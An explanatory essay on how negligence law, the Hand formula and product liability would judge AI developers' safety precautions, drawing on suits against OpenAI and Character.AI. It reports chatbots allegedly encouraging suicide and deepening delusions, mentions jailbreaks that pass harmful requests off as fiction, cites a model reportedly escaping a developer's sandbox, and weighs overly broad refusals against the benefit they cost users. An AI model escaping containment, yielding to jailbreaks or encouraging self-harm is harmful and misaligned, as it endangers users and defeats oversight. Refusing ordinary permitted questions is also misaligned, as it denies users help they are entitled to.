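# How negligence tests and state-of-the-art defences would judge AI safety precautions

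## What the law asks of a precaution

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. It applies even without a contract between the two sides or a statute about the activity. A driver owes care to pedestrians, and a company that trains or uses an AI model owes it to the people the model might foreseeably injure. AI companies therefore already face considerable liability under existing law, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, and it varies by state. England has its own judge-made version, and each EU country has its own law of fault.

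### The four elements of negligence

A café has a loose tread on its basement stairs. The owner hears about it on Monday and does nothing, and on Thursday a customer falls and breaks her wrist. To win a negligence claim, she has to prove four things: the owner owed her care (duty); leaving the tread loose for three days, without a repair or a warning sign, fell short of that care (breach); she fell because of the tread and not, say, an untied shoelace (causation); and she was injured (damage). A customer who stumbles but isn't hurt has no claim, however careless the owner was.

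Courts assess precautions when they decide breach, but an AI negligence case can fail on any of the other elements. The duty of care is broad for bodily injury and property damage and much narrower for financial loss or distress. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under present doctrine, the consumer would probably recover nothing in negligence because the developer owed no duty to protect anyone from that kind of loss. Defendants also contest duty in cases of physical injury. In one suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

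Causation can also be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a thief uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. And when a criminal used the model to cause the injury, many courts will ask whether the developer could have foreseen that kind of misuse.

### The barge and the formula

The best-known account of how to judge breach is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from the tug *Carroll*, which had come to move a nearby barge, adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines and returned to the tug. Soon afterwards all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller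 broke a hole in her hull, and she sank.

Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak. The bargee, the attendant supplied by its owner, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. He afterwards invented a story to explain his absence. The owner wanted the tug's side to pay for the loss, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless as well.

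Hand reasoned that no general rule could say when a barge needs an attendant, because the answer depends on three things: the probability that she will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. He put this as algebra. If the probability is P, the injury L and the burden B, the owner is liable for leaving out the precaution when

B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Suppose the café's loose tread has a one in fifty chance of causing a fall this month, and a fall costs about £10,000. Then P × L is £200. The owner should pay for a £40 repair, and need not rebuild the staircase for £5,000. (This assumes that the repair removes the whole risk. A measure that removes part of it earns credit only for that part.)

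Hand supplied no figures. He wrote that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled only that in those conditions it was fair to require a bargee, the barge's attendant, to be aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had some excuse for being away. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, because a bargee aboard would have called for help once the hull was leaking. It bore no share of the damage from the barges breaking loose, because Hand saw no reason to think that the tug's men would have listened to the bargee about the lines.

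The same three factors appear in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The main considerations in judging reasonable care are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce the harm. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges rely on them heavily. English judges weigh much the same factors without using a formula.

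Most American jurors, however, never hear of B, P or L. The judge tells them to decide whether the defendant used reasonable care. In *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a teaching text from the University of Connecticut, Pandya (2025) presents the formula as a way to argue about what reasonable care means in a particular case, and warns that nobody can apply it mechanically. The evidence for each number is often thin and usually in dispute. Hand similarly cautioned in a later case, in 1949, that such formulas draw attention to the right factors but that the factors are hard to estimate. The approach also does not cover defendants who owe more than ordinary care, such as railways and other common carriers. Courts can expect them to take precautions that cost more than they save.

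So a company that has calculated B and P × L for a safeguard can use the figures to argue its case, but a jury may disagree.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is one of several legal grounds for compensation, and the precaution matters differently under each. Suppose a gas heater explodes in a café and injures a customer. If the owner had skipped the heater's yearly service, the customer can sue him in negligence, and the case will be about the missed service.

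If the blast came instead from a firm storing explosives next door, the customer may not need to prove fault. US courts impose strict liability on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which means the firm is liable even if its precautions were perfect. To decide whether an activity belongs on the list, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity benefits society and how common it is in the area. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that developing the most capable AI models could conceivably join the list, but courts are reluctant to lengthen it. Courts also tend not to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands.

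The customer might also sue the heater's manufacturer under product liability, where the question is whether the heater was defective. In the United States, this liability is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it strict. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a heater that left the factory with a cracked valve. If the customer alleges a design defect, meaning a flaw in the whole product line, courts usually compare the design with a feasible safer one. That comparison is much like Hand's, with a missing design feature in place of a missing precaution.

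Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that it took care, but it has a few defences, including the development risk defence for defects that existing science could not reveal.

### Whether an AI model is a product

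US law has not yet settled which of these rules governs an AI model. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

The most prominent ruling so far came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbot characters. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions within it. The ruling is useful to claimants but fragile as a precedent, because a trial judge made it when deciding whether the case could proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

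OpenAI disagrees, and in October 2026 it told another Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A California court has ordered that twelve suits against the company be coordinated under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports, but the title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

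In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, proposes that an AI output functions like a product when a court can judge its safety without examining how the provider behaved. A companion chatbot marketed to teenagers carries an implied promise that talking to it is reasonably safe, and a court can test that promise by reading the conversations, so the chatbot functions like a product. A model that writes short stories carries no implied promise that they are true, so it functions like a service in that use. Awkwardly, a single general-purpose model could be both. Geistfeld accepts this, but he would still extend liability along the whole chain of distribution for all of the model's outputs.

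If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, it would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary whose author thinks chatbot output is protected. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

Legislatures can impose liability regardless of whether a provider's precautions were reasonable. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had used all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill would cover businesses that make chatbots available as well as the companies that develop them. It was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

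The EU's directive defines "product" to include software, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2026).

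The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of non-professional data. If an AI agent damaged a firm's servers, the firm would have to rely on contract or national fault law, both of which the directive leaves in place. Because "information" is not a product under the directive, it is debatable whether the directive covers injuries caused purely by what a chatbot writes. The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 uses the term "goods", which makes it doubtful whether the Act covers standalone software.

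### Developers and deployers

Negligence law expects people to take precautions that are within their power, so it matters what each party controls. A developer is the company that trains a model and decides how it is tested, secured and released. It chooses the training data and how far to extend the model's abilities with further training. It guards the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and decides whether outsiders can use the model only through its own servers or can download the weights and run them anywhere. Once the weights have been downloaded, the developer has lost most of its power to correct a mistake.

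A deployer is the business or professional that uses someone else's model on customers, patients, staff or the public. A hospital that buys a model to sort referrals cannot retrain it, but the hospital can decide which referrals the model sees, whether a nurse checks the results, and when to switch the model off. The distinction between deployer and developer is not always clear, because a deployer may train a model further on its own data and so take over some of the developer's choices.

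Developers also use their own models internally, before release or without ever releasing them, and in those cases it matters whether a claim is brought in negligence or product liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. US product liability law would hardly apply because the company has sold nothing. It would also hardly apply to stolen weights or many open-source releases. This gap is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for treating negligence as the foundation of liability, even if courts decide that AI models are products.

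### The order of the questions

A precaution is easiest to judge in a fixed order, because nobody can estimate the cost of a measure until the claimant has named it. *Carroll Towing* includes all the steps.

Which measure was missing? An attendant on board in daylight. Lawyers call this the untaken precaution.

Keeping a bargee aboard would have cost the owner very little compared with the loss of a barge and a cargo of flour, because the charter already included a bargee from eight to four and the barges broke loose at about two.

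Whether a precaution was required can depend on what others did. Hand declined to decide whether attendants also had to stay overnight, because the harbour's custom might have been different, and if so, he thought custom should decide the matter.

Crews were shifting barges in and out all day, so the owner could reasonably have expected that some of them would hurry and do the work badly, even though it could not have predicted this particular tug.

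Hand's ruling that the bargee should have been aboard depended on the circumstances, which were short January days in a port at the height of a war. He might have excused the bargee's absence at a quiet mooring in peacetime.

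## Naming the safety measure that was missing

According to a formulation that Guttel quotes in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (2007), a claimant has to show that an untaken precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it. In *Carroll Towing*, the tug's side argued that the barge's owner should have kept a bargee aboard. Had it argued only that the owner was careless with its barges, Hand could not have told whether a more careful owner would have lost the barge anyway.

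### Why "be safer" is not a precaution

The choice of precaution determines what goes into Hand's comparison, since a measure's benefit is only the risk it removes. It also affects causation, as the law professor Mark Grady explains in *Causation and Foreseeability* (2013). He imagines a driver who speeds through a school zone at 45 miles an hour and hits a child. If the car left a ninety-foot skid mark, the driver could have stopped in time at a reasonable speed, so the speeding caused the injury. If the child jumped out from behind a bush directly in front of the car, the speeding made no difference, because only a driver going about a mile an hour could have stopped, and the law doesn't require anyone to drive that slowly.

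Claimants need to name a measure that would have made a difference but that a court would still be willing to require. Never releasing the model would have prevented every injury it caused, but a court may well think that too much to ask. A helpline number at the bottom of the screen costs almost nothing, but the developer can reply that the user would have ignored it.

American courts often throw out cases in which the claimant doesn't name a measure the defendant should have taken. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, cites a Tennessee case about a boy who was hurt in a Home Depot store while his older sister rocked him on a roll of carpet. His parents could not identify the object that cut him or say what the store could have done about it, and they lost without a trial. A claim that an AI company should have made its model safer has the same weakness. Nobody can estimate what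 that would have cost, and the company could never prove that it had done enough. A stronger claim would be that the company should have tested how the model answers a suicidal teenager after two hundred messages. An engineer can estimate the cost of that test, and an expert can say whether it would have exposed the fault.

A claimant's chances also depend on whether the complaint is about a missing system or a lapse in an existing one. In a Georgia case that Grady describes, security staff and police at a dangerous nightclub searched every customer in two steps but missed a weapon carried by a man who then attacked the claimant. The club won, and Grady reads the ruling as a refusal to punish investment in safety by making the club liable for every lapse. He also finds that American juries routinely forgive momentary failures, such as a driver's failure to check a blind spot. So a claimant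 would usually do better to argue that a developer had no process for reviewing alarming conversations than that a reviewer missed one.

### Measures from testing to withdrawal

Before release, developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. A claimant might say that the developer should have measured how often the model goes along with a user's delusions late in long conversations. The developer will reply that no test finds everything. Ramakrishnan accepts that a little extra training or added software can make a model much better at a task, and that people may discover the most effective ways to draw out its dangerous abilities only after release. This is a better excuse for missing an obscure hacking skill than for missing how a chatbot usually talks to unhappy teenagers, because testers can simulate those conversations.

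Safety training makes a model less likely to behave badly. Its effect can wear off over a long conversation, and users can get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. A claimant who names better training as the missing precaution may therefore need to name a second measure, in case the training fails.

Some precautions apply before anyone outside the company has used the model. Developers test models, and use them for their own research, in computer environments that are supposed to be sealed off. Ramakrishnan notes that a misbehaving model has already escaped from one leading developer and caused trouble outside it. In such cases the missing measure can be an ordinary one, such as closing an internet connection that the test did not need or taking away a password.

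The weights also need protection from employees and from outside attackers, who may work for a hostile government. A thief who has the weights can remove the safety training and use all of the model's capabilities. If the thief then injured someone, the claimant would name an ordinary security measure, such as a limit on which employees can copy the weights, even though the thief was a criminal the developer never dealt with.

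Developers have the most options at release. A developer can offer the model only through its own website and servers, publish the weights, give trusted users more access than the public (structured release), or widen access gradually (staged release). OpenAI used staged release in 2019, when it released the smallest version of GPT-2 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. In 2026 it asked people who wanted its models for high-risk cybersecurity work to verify their identity. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that passes queries on some topics to a less capable model. These examples help claimants because they make it hard for a developer to argue that restricting access is impossible.

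Publishing a model's weights also benefits safety, because it lets outside researchers examine the model in ways that access through a company's servers does not allow. If a claimant argues that the developer should have kept the weights private, the burden of that precaution includes the loss of this research as well as the developer's lost business.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use of the model for suspicious requests and attempts to train the safeguards away. It can check ages and professional credentials, direct a distressed user to help, suspend a user, and correct or withdraw the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court treated withdrawal as part of reasonable care, holding that a drug company's duty runs from giving warnings to taking a drug off the market if it is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that has published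 its weights can stop distributing them, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

### What claimants have named so far

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the missing measures was a check on users' ages. Because Judge Conway ruled before any trial, she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. She did not find that the company was careless to leave out age checks, or that they would have saved Garcia's son. Character.AI and Google have agreed to settle the case along with four related ones, so a jury is unlikely to decide either point.

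The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI omitted precautions both before launching its GPT-4o model and while ChatGPT was in use. According to their complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch up to May 13, 2024 to beat a Google launch by a day, which squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and he overruled staff who wanted more time. The family also say ChatGPT lacked safeguards that would have ended conversations about suicide and directed Adam towards help.

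If the allegations are true, the shortened testing is more damning, but the missing crisis safeguard is probably easier to connect to the death. To win on testing, the family would have to show that the lost weeks would have revealed how the model behaved in long, intimate conversations, and that OpenAI would then have fixed the problem. A safeguard that stopped the conversations would have addressed the danger directly.

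Later complaints repeat the point about testing. In December 2025 a bank sued over a killing, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed the killer's delusion that his mother was plotting against him. The bank also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short.

The suits that states filed against OpenAI in 2026 rely mainly on claims of deception. Florida sued in June for public nuisance and under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable without disclosing that it makes mistakes, and collected children's data without parental oversight. Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling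 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states filed separately, but that their complaints share lawyers and much of their text. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little testing, that users can easily get around some of its guardrails, and that it did not take proper steps to find out which users were children. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also cite the company's admissions about an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, over which California has brought its own suit.

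A deception claim depends on what the company told the public. The state generally does not have to prove that a particular measure would have prevented a particular death, so these suits could succeed without a court deciding what a reasonable developer would have done.

The private suits of October 2026 plead negligence as well as product liability. In one, the father of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old who lived in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the case with another firm, says the boy had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient. The father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' word for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to *Families Suing OpenAI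 Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). A filter that looks for talk of self-harm might have missed much of this. The measure most likely to have prevented his death may be the much larger one of keeping fifteen-year-olds from having open-ended conversations with the chatbot at all. The father argues for something close to that when he asks what purpose there is in engaging with children.

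Some of the other suits, at least in summary, describe bad behaviour more clearly than they describe a missing measure. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. A court could easily restate this as a missing precaution, namely that the model should refuse to write such schedules and send the patient to a doctor. The precaution is harder to identify in the case described by Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, where a man with bipolar disorder blames "a lack of safeguards" for the way ChatGPT deepened his delusions, and his lawyers will have to say which safeguards he means.

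The proceeding in San Francisco that began with 12 suits had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits make many allegations about what OpenAI failed to do, but they have so far produced no findings on whether the law required it.

### Harms outside the duty of care

Naming a precise measure does not help a claimant if the developer owed no duty to prevent that kind of harm. American courts have long refused most claims for pure economic loss, which is lost money without injury to the claimant's body or property. They worry that such claims would have no natural limit. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a repair yard carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller, and the business that had hired the boat could not recover what the delay cost it.

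Negligence law has a similar gap for emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Under existing law, the developer would probably owe nothing. The Raine and Habib families are suing over deaths, which negligence law clearly covers, but this limit may be more of a problem for users who suffered delusions and survived.

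To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as fraud. He opposes a general duty to avoid causing distress. Many users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and a duty that broad could let them sue over the withdrawal, making developers liable for using one of their own safety measures. He supports the narrower duty with *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge called the loss purely economic, but the majority thought it mattered more that the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. The argument is at least as strong against a developer, which made its agent rather than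 hiring it. But the claimants in *Moore* could point to the employee's earlier conduct, whereas the warning signs for a new model may exist only in the developer's own tests.

Law360 reports that OpenAI invokes misuse by third parties as a limit on its liability in the Florida State University suit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Judges often decide such arguments by looking at the measure the claimant proposes. In *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co.* (1997), a rubbish truck noisily emptied a bin near a riding trail in Los Angeles, and a horse bolted and threw its rider. The rider suggested that the company should have changed its collection times, closed off the area or given riders a timetable. California's highest court held that the company owed him no duty. Grady regards this as Hand's comparison in another form, because the court mostly explained why the suggested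 measures were too burdensome. The court also made clear that it would have decided differently if the driver had seen the horse, since he would then have needed only to wait.

A chatbot company could be in either position. If the claimant argues that the company should have read every conversation in the country for signs of violence, a judge may well find no duty. If the company's own monitoring had already flagged this user, the claimant can propose a much smaller precaution, perhaps that someone should have looked at the conversation and closed the account.

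### When the claimant can show only what the model did

Some claimants have little evidence beyond a chat log, which shows that a chatbot urged a user to kill himself but not which test the company skipped. Ramakrishnan expects that most such claimants could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but the expense and uncertainty of looking for it may lead them to accept a smaller settlement or not to sue. They may also struggle to find an expert witness, because many independent specialists used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to their models.

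He therefore proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a case to the jury. The claimant would have to prove that the model behaved in an obviously flawed way and that this caused the injury, but would need no further evidence of breach. The jury could then find the developer negligent but would not have to. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

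The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but such accidents do not usually happen when people are careful. In one American version of the rule, the test is whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan finds this unhelpful for AI because control is weak evidence of carelessness. He prefers the version in the *Restatement (Third)*, where the test is whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent. If a model eggs on a suicidal user, he reasons, the developer either failed to take a measure that would have revealed a serious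 risk of this, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its users or third parties. Encouraging suicide would meet both tests, while a wrong answer to a difficult medical question might meet neither.

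One objection is that the rule would let companies keep their secrets. A claimant who must prove carelessness has to search internal emails and test results, and what they find can damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls this way. If the chat log is enough evidence, claimants have less reason to search.

Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make an injured person with a good case pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He also doubts that plaintiffs would stop investigating, because punitive damages, and in practice damages for pain and suffering, depend on how badly the company behaved. He cites the Raine complaint and others like it, which already describe rushed testing in detail. But those families sued under the present rules and had every reason to collect proof of breach, so their complaints are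 weaker evidence than they seem. The point about damages does not depend on them and is more persuasive, at least for cases that reach trial. A company that fears a large award may settle first, as Character.AI did, and a quick settlement can keep its records private under either rule.

Bad behaviour by a model does not necessarily show that its developer was careless. Grady observes that a surgical team that leaves a sponge in a patient has not necessarily taken too little care overall, because people who repeat a task often enough will sometimes fail at it. A popular chatbot repeats its task on an enormous scale, and its safeguards are imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. One appalling reply among billions is therefore poor evidence of negligence, but months of such replies to the same user are much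 better evidence, because the developer had time to catch them through monitoring. Under the milder version of Ramakrishnan's rule, a developer could still show the jury its failure rate, list the measures it had taken, and argue that a further measure would have cost too much for the risk it removed.

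## Weighing the cost of a measure against the harm it prevents

Once the claimant has named a measure, the court can compare what it would have cost with the harm it would have prevented. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, and many can be taken to different degrees. A developer can test a model for one week or six, or hire ten people or a thousand to review alarming conversations. The useful comparison is therefore between the cost of each additional precaution and the expected harm it would prevent.

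### The next measure

This is the marginal form of the Hand formula. If a further measure costs ΔB and lowers the probability of harm by ΔP, the developer should take it when

ΔB < ΔP × L

If the measure also makes the harm less severe, the right-hand side is the total reduction in P × L. The developer has done enough when any further measure would cost more than the resulting reduction in P × L.

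Pandya gives the example of a railway whose coal-fired trains have a 50% chance each year of setting fire to crops, at an average loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 and cut the chance of a fire to 30%, which saves $40,000, so the railway is negligent if it doesn't install them. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire, but it would cost $200,000 and save only $100,000, or $60,000 if the arresters were already in place.

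Some measures are worth taking only together. In a second version of the problem, the arresters cost $50,000, and a water tank for dousing fires costs $15,000 but saves only $12,500 by itself. Neither is worth its price alone. Together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500, because the tank is far more effective on a train that also has arresters. The same might be true of software that flags conversations about suicide and the staff who read what it flags. The software is of little use if nobody reads the flagged conversations, and the staff can't find the right ones without it. A claimant would do well to name both measures, so that the company can't argue that each is not worth its cost alone.

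### Three safety regimes

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose a basic safety regime for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. The last two columns below compare each regime's marginal cost with its marginal benefit.

| Regime | Total cost | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Extra cost of the step | Expected harm removed by the step |
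|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step saves more than it costs, so the developer owes the comprehensive regime. Each dollar removes $200 of expected harm in the first step, $25 in the second and a little over $5 in the third. A developer that stopped at the advanced regime could truthfully tell a jury that it had cut the risk by three quarters. It would still have been careless, because another $150 million would have removed $800 million of expected harm. (Ramakrishnan gives this developer only $5 billion in assets, which weakens its incentive to pay for safety but doesn't change what reasonable care requires.)

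A fourth regime might cost $1 billion and remove the risk entirely, preventing $4 billion of expected harm. The comprehensive regime already prevents $3.8 billion of that harm for $200 million. Moving to the fourth regime would therefore cost another $800 million and prevent another $200 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula does not require it. A claimant who compares the fourth regime with no precautions at all will hide this, because its total cost is well below the total harm it prevents. A defendant can mislead in the opposite direction by bundling a cheap, useful measure with an extravagant one and pricing them together.

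The figures don't have to be exact. The comprehensive regime would still be worth its extra $150 million if the catastrophe cost $40 billion instead of $200 billion, or if the step reduced the chance by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.4. A court can often reach a firm answer from rough estimates, but even a rough estimate may be impossible for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### What a safeguard costs

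The burden of a precaution includes what the defendant gives up as well as what it spends. In Pandya's next version of the railway example, the railway earns $350,000 a year from enthusiasts who want to ride behind a coal-fired engine. Electrification now costs only $35,000, the same as the spark arresters, and prevents the same number of fires. But the railway would also lose $210,000 in profit as enthusiasts stayed away, so the true cost of electrification is $245,000, which is too much to spend to save $40,000.

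An AI developer spends engineers' time and computing on safety. If a second model checks every answer before the user sees it, the developer pays for the check on every request, including the millions that are harmless. Extra testing also delays the launch, so the developer loses sales and its customers wait longer for a better model.

How much a delay should count as a cost is debatable. The Raine family allege that OpenAI shortened its testing to launch a day before Google. If OpenAI had delayed the launch by some weeks to test for longer, and customers had used Google's model in the meantime, OpenAI would have lost revenue, but the public would have lost much less because it would still have had a chatbot. A court could reasonably give little weight to revenue that only moves from one company to its rival. It should give more weight to a delay that leaves patients without a diagnostic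 tool that has no substitute.

### Pricing deaths

The harm to be weighed includes property damage, injury and death, and it covers everyone the risk foreseeably threatens, including people who are not customers. Judge Learned Hand counted the danger that a loose barge poses to the ships around it. A developer deciding how well to guard a model that can break into computers should likewise count the harm to the owners of those computers, most of whom will never have used the model.

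Repair bills give a value for property damage. For deaths, US agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the price people put on small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the example of workers who receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a one in 10,000 chance of death. Among 10,000 such workers, one can be expected to die, and together they receive an extra $9.1 million. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million as its value for 2012 and now uses $14.2 million.

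Courts award much less than this when someone dies. Damages mainly replace the family's lost income, and Viscusi, a law and economics professor at Vanderbilt University, puts the value of a statistical life at about ten times a worker's lost earnings. A company that values deaths at what it expects to pay in court will therefore skip measures that are well worth taking. Suppose a team to review conversations about suicide would cost $20 million a year and prevent two deaths. At $14.2 million each, preventing the deaths is worth $28.4 million, so the developer should hire the team. If the developer used a tenth of that value, the benefit would come to only $2.8 million and the team would not seem worth its cost.

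Viscusi applies the method to General Motors, which in 2014 recalled cars with faulty ignition switches after years of inaction. The recall cost an estimated $100 million. GM acknowledged thirteen deaths, which came to $118 million at the official value of a life at the time, so the recall was worthwhile even without counting injuries. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation scheme had accepted fifty death claims, which raised the total to $455 million. Viscusi concedes that this calculation uses hindsight. A negligence case should count the deaths that GM should have expected when it decided to do nothing.

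Even official values of a life are contested. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), the US regulator of household goods, withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing lives. One reason it gave was that the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to support the rules the agency wanted. It returned to a method in line with other agencies'. American negligence law does not bind a jury to any agency's figure, but an expert witness who starts from one is harder to accuse of inventing a number.

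### Benefits to people outside the case

Safeguards can also take something away from people who have never heard of the lawsuit. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that a filter refusing all such questions would save two lives a year, worth $28.4 million, but would turn away ten million ordinary enquiries. If each answer is worth $5 to the person who asked, the filter destroys $50 million of benefit and is not worth having. A narrower filter, which refuses only when the conversation shows signs of distress, might save one life, worth $14.2 million, and turn away 100,000 enquiries worth $500,000. The developer should install the narrow filter. (Refusals can also kill, if somebody who gets no answer guesses the dose, and those deaths belong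 in the sum too.)

Most of that $50 million loss falls on users, because they keep most of the value of a good answer. Pandya defines a precaution's cost as what the defendant pays or forgoes, which would exclude nearly all of the $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks the law has to count users' losses too. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* supports him, since it weighs the size of a risk against the social utility of the defendant's conduct.

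Ramakrishnan reasons that a company that pays for all the harm it does, but collects only part of the benefit it creates, will do too little good. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used its model's answers about doses to harm himself would train the model to refuse far too often, but if it had to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interest would match the public's. Ramakrishnan also imagines a beginner who learns enough programming from a model to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay for the theft just because its model taught well.

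An old reply to this comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), in which an English judge said that a dangerous machine is a public mischief and ought to be suppressed if its profits will not cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan answers that real markets do not work so neatly, and that liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines off the market. Some scholars would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise whatever benefits the public. But a general subsidy to AI companies would not change the developer's decision about doses. The developer would still do better by refusing the question unless the government paid it specifically for answering questions of that kind. Legislatures are unlikely to attempt anything so detailed.

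This argument is persuasive, but a developer could easily overstate it. The comparison should include only the benefits that the missing measure would have sacrificed. A company that left out the narrow filter cannot cite every illness its chatbot has helped to diagnose, because the chatbot could have given almost all of that help with the filter in place.

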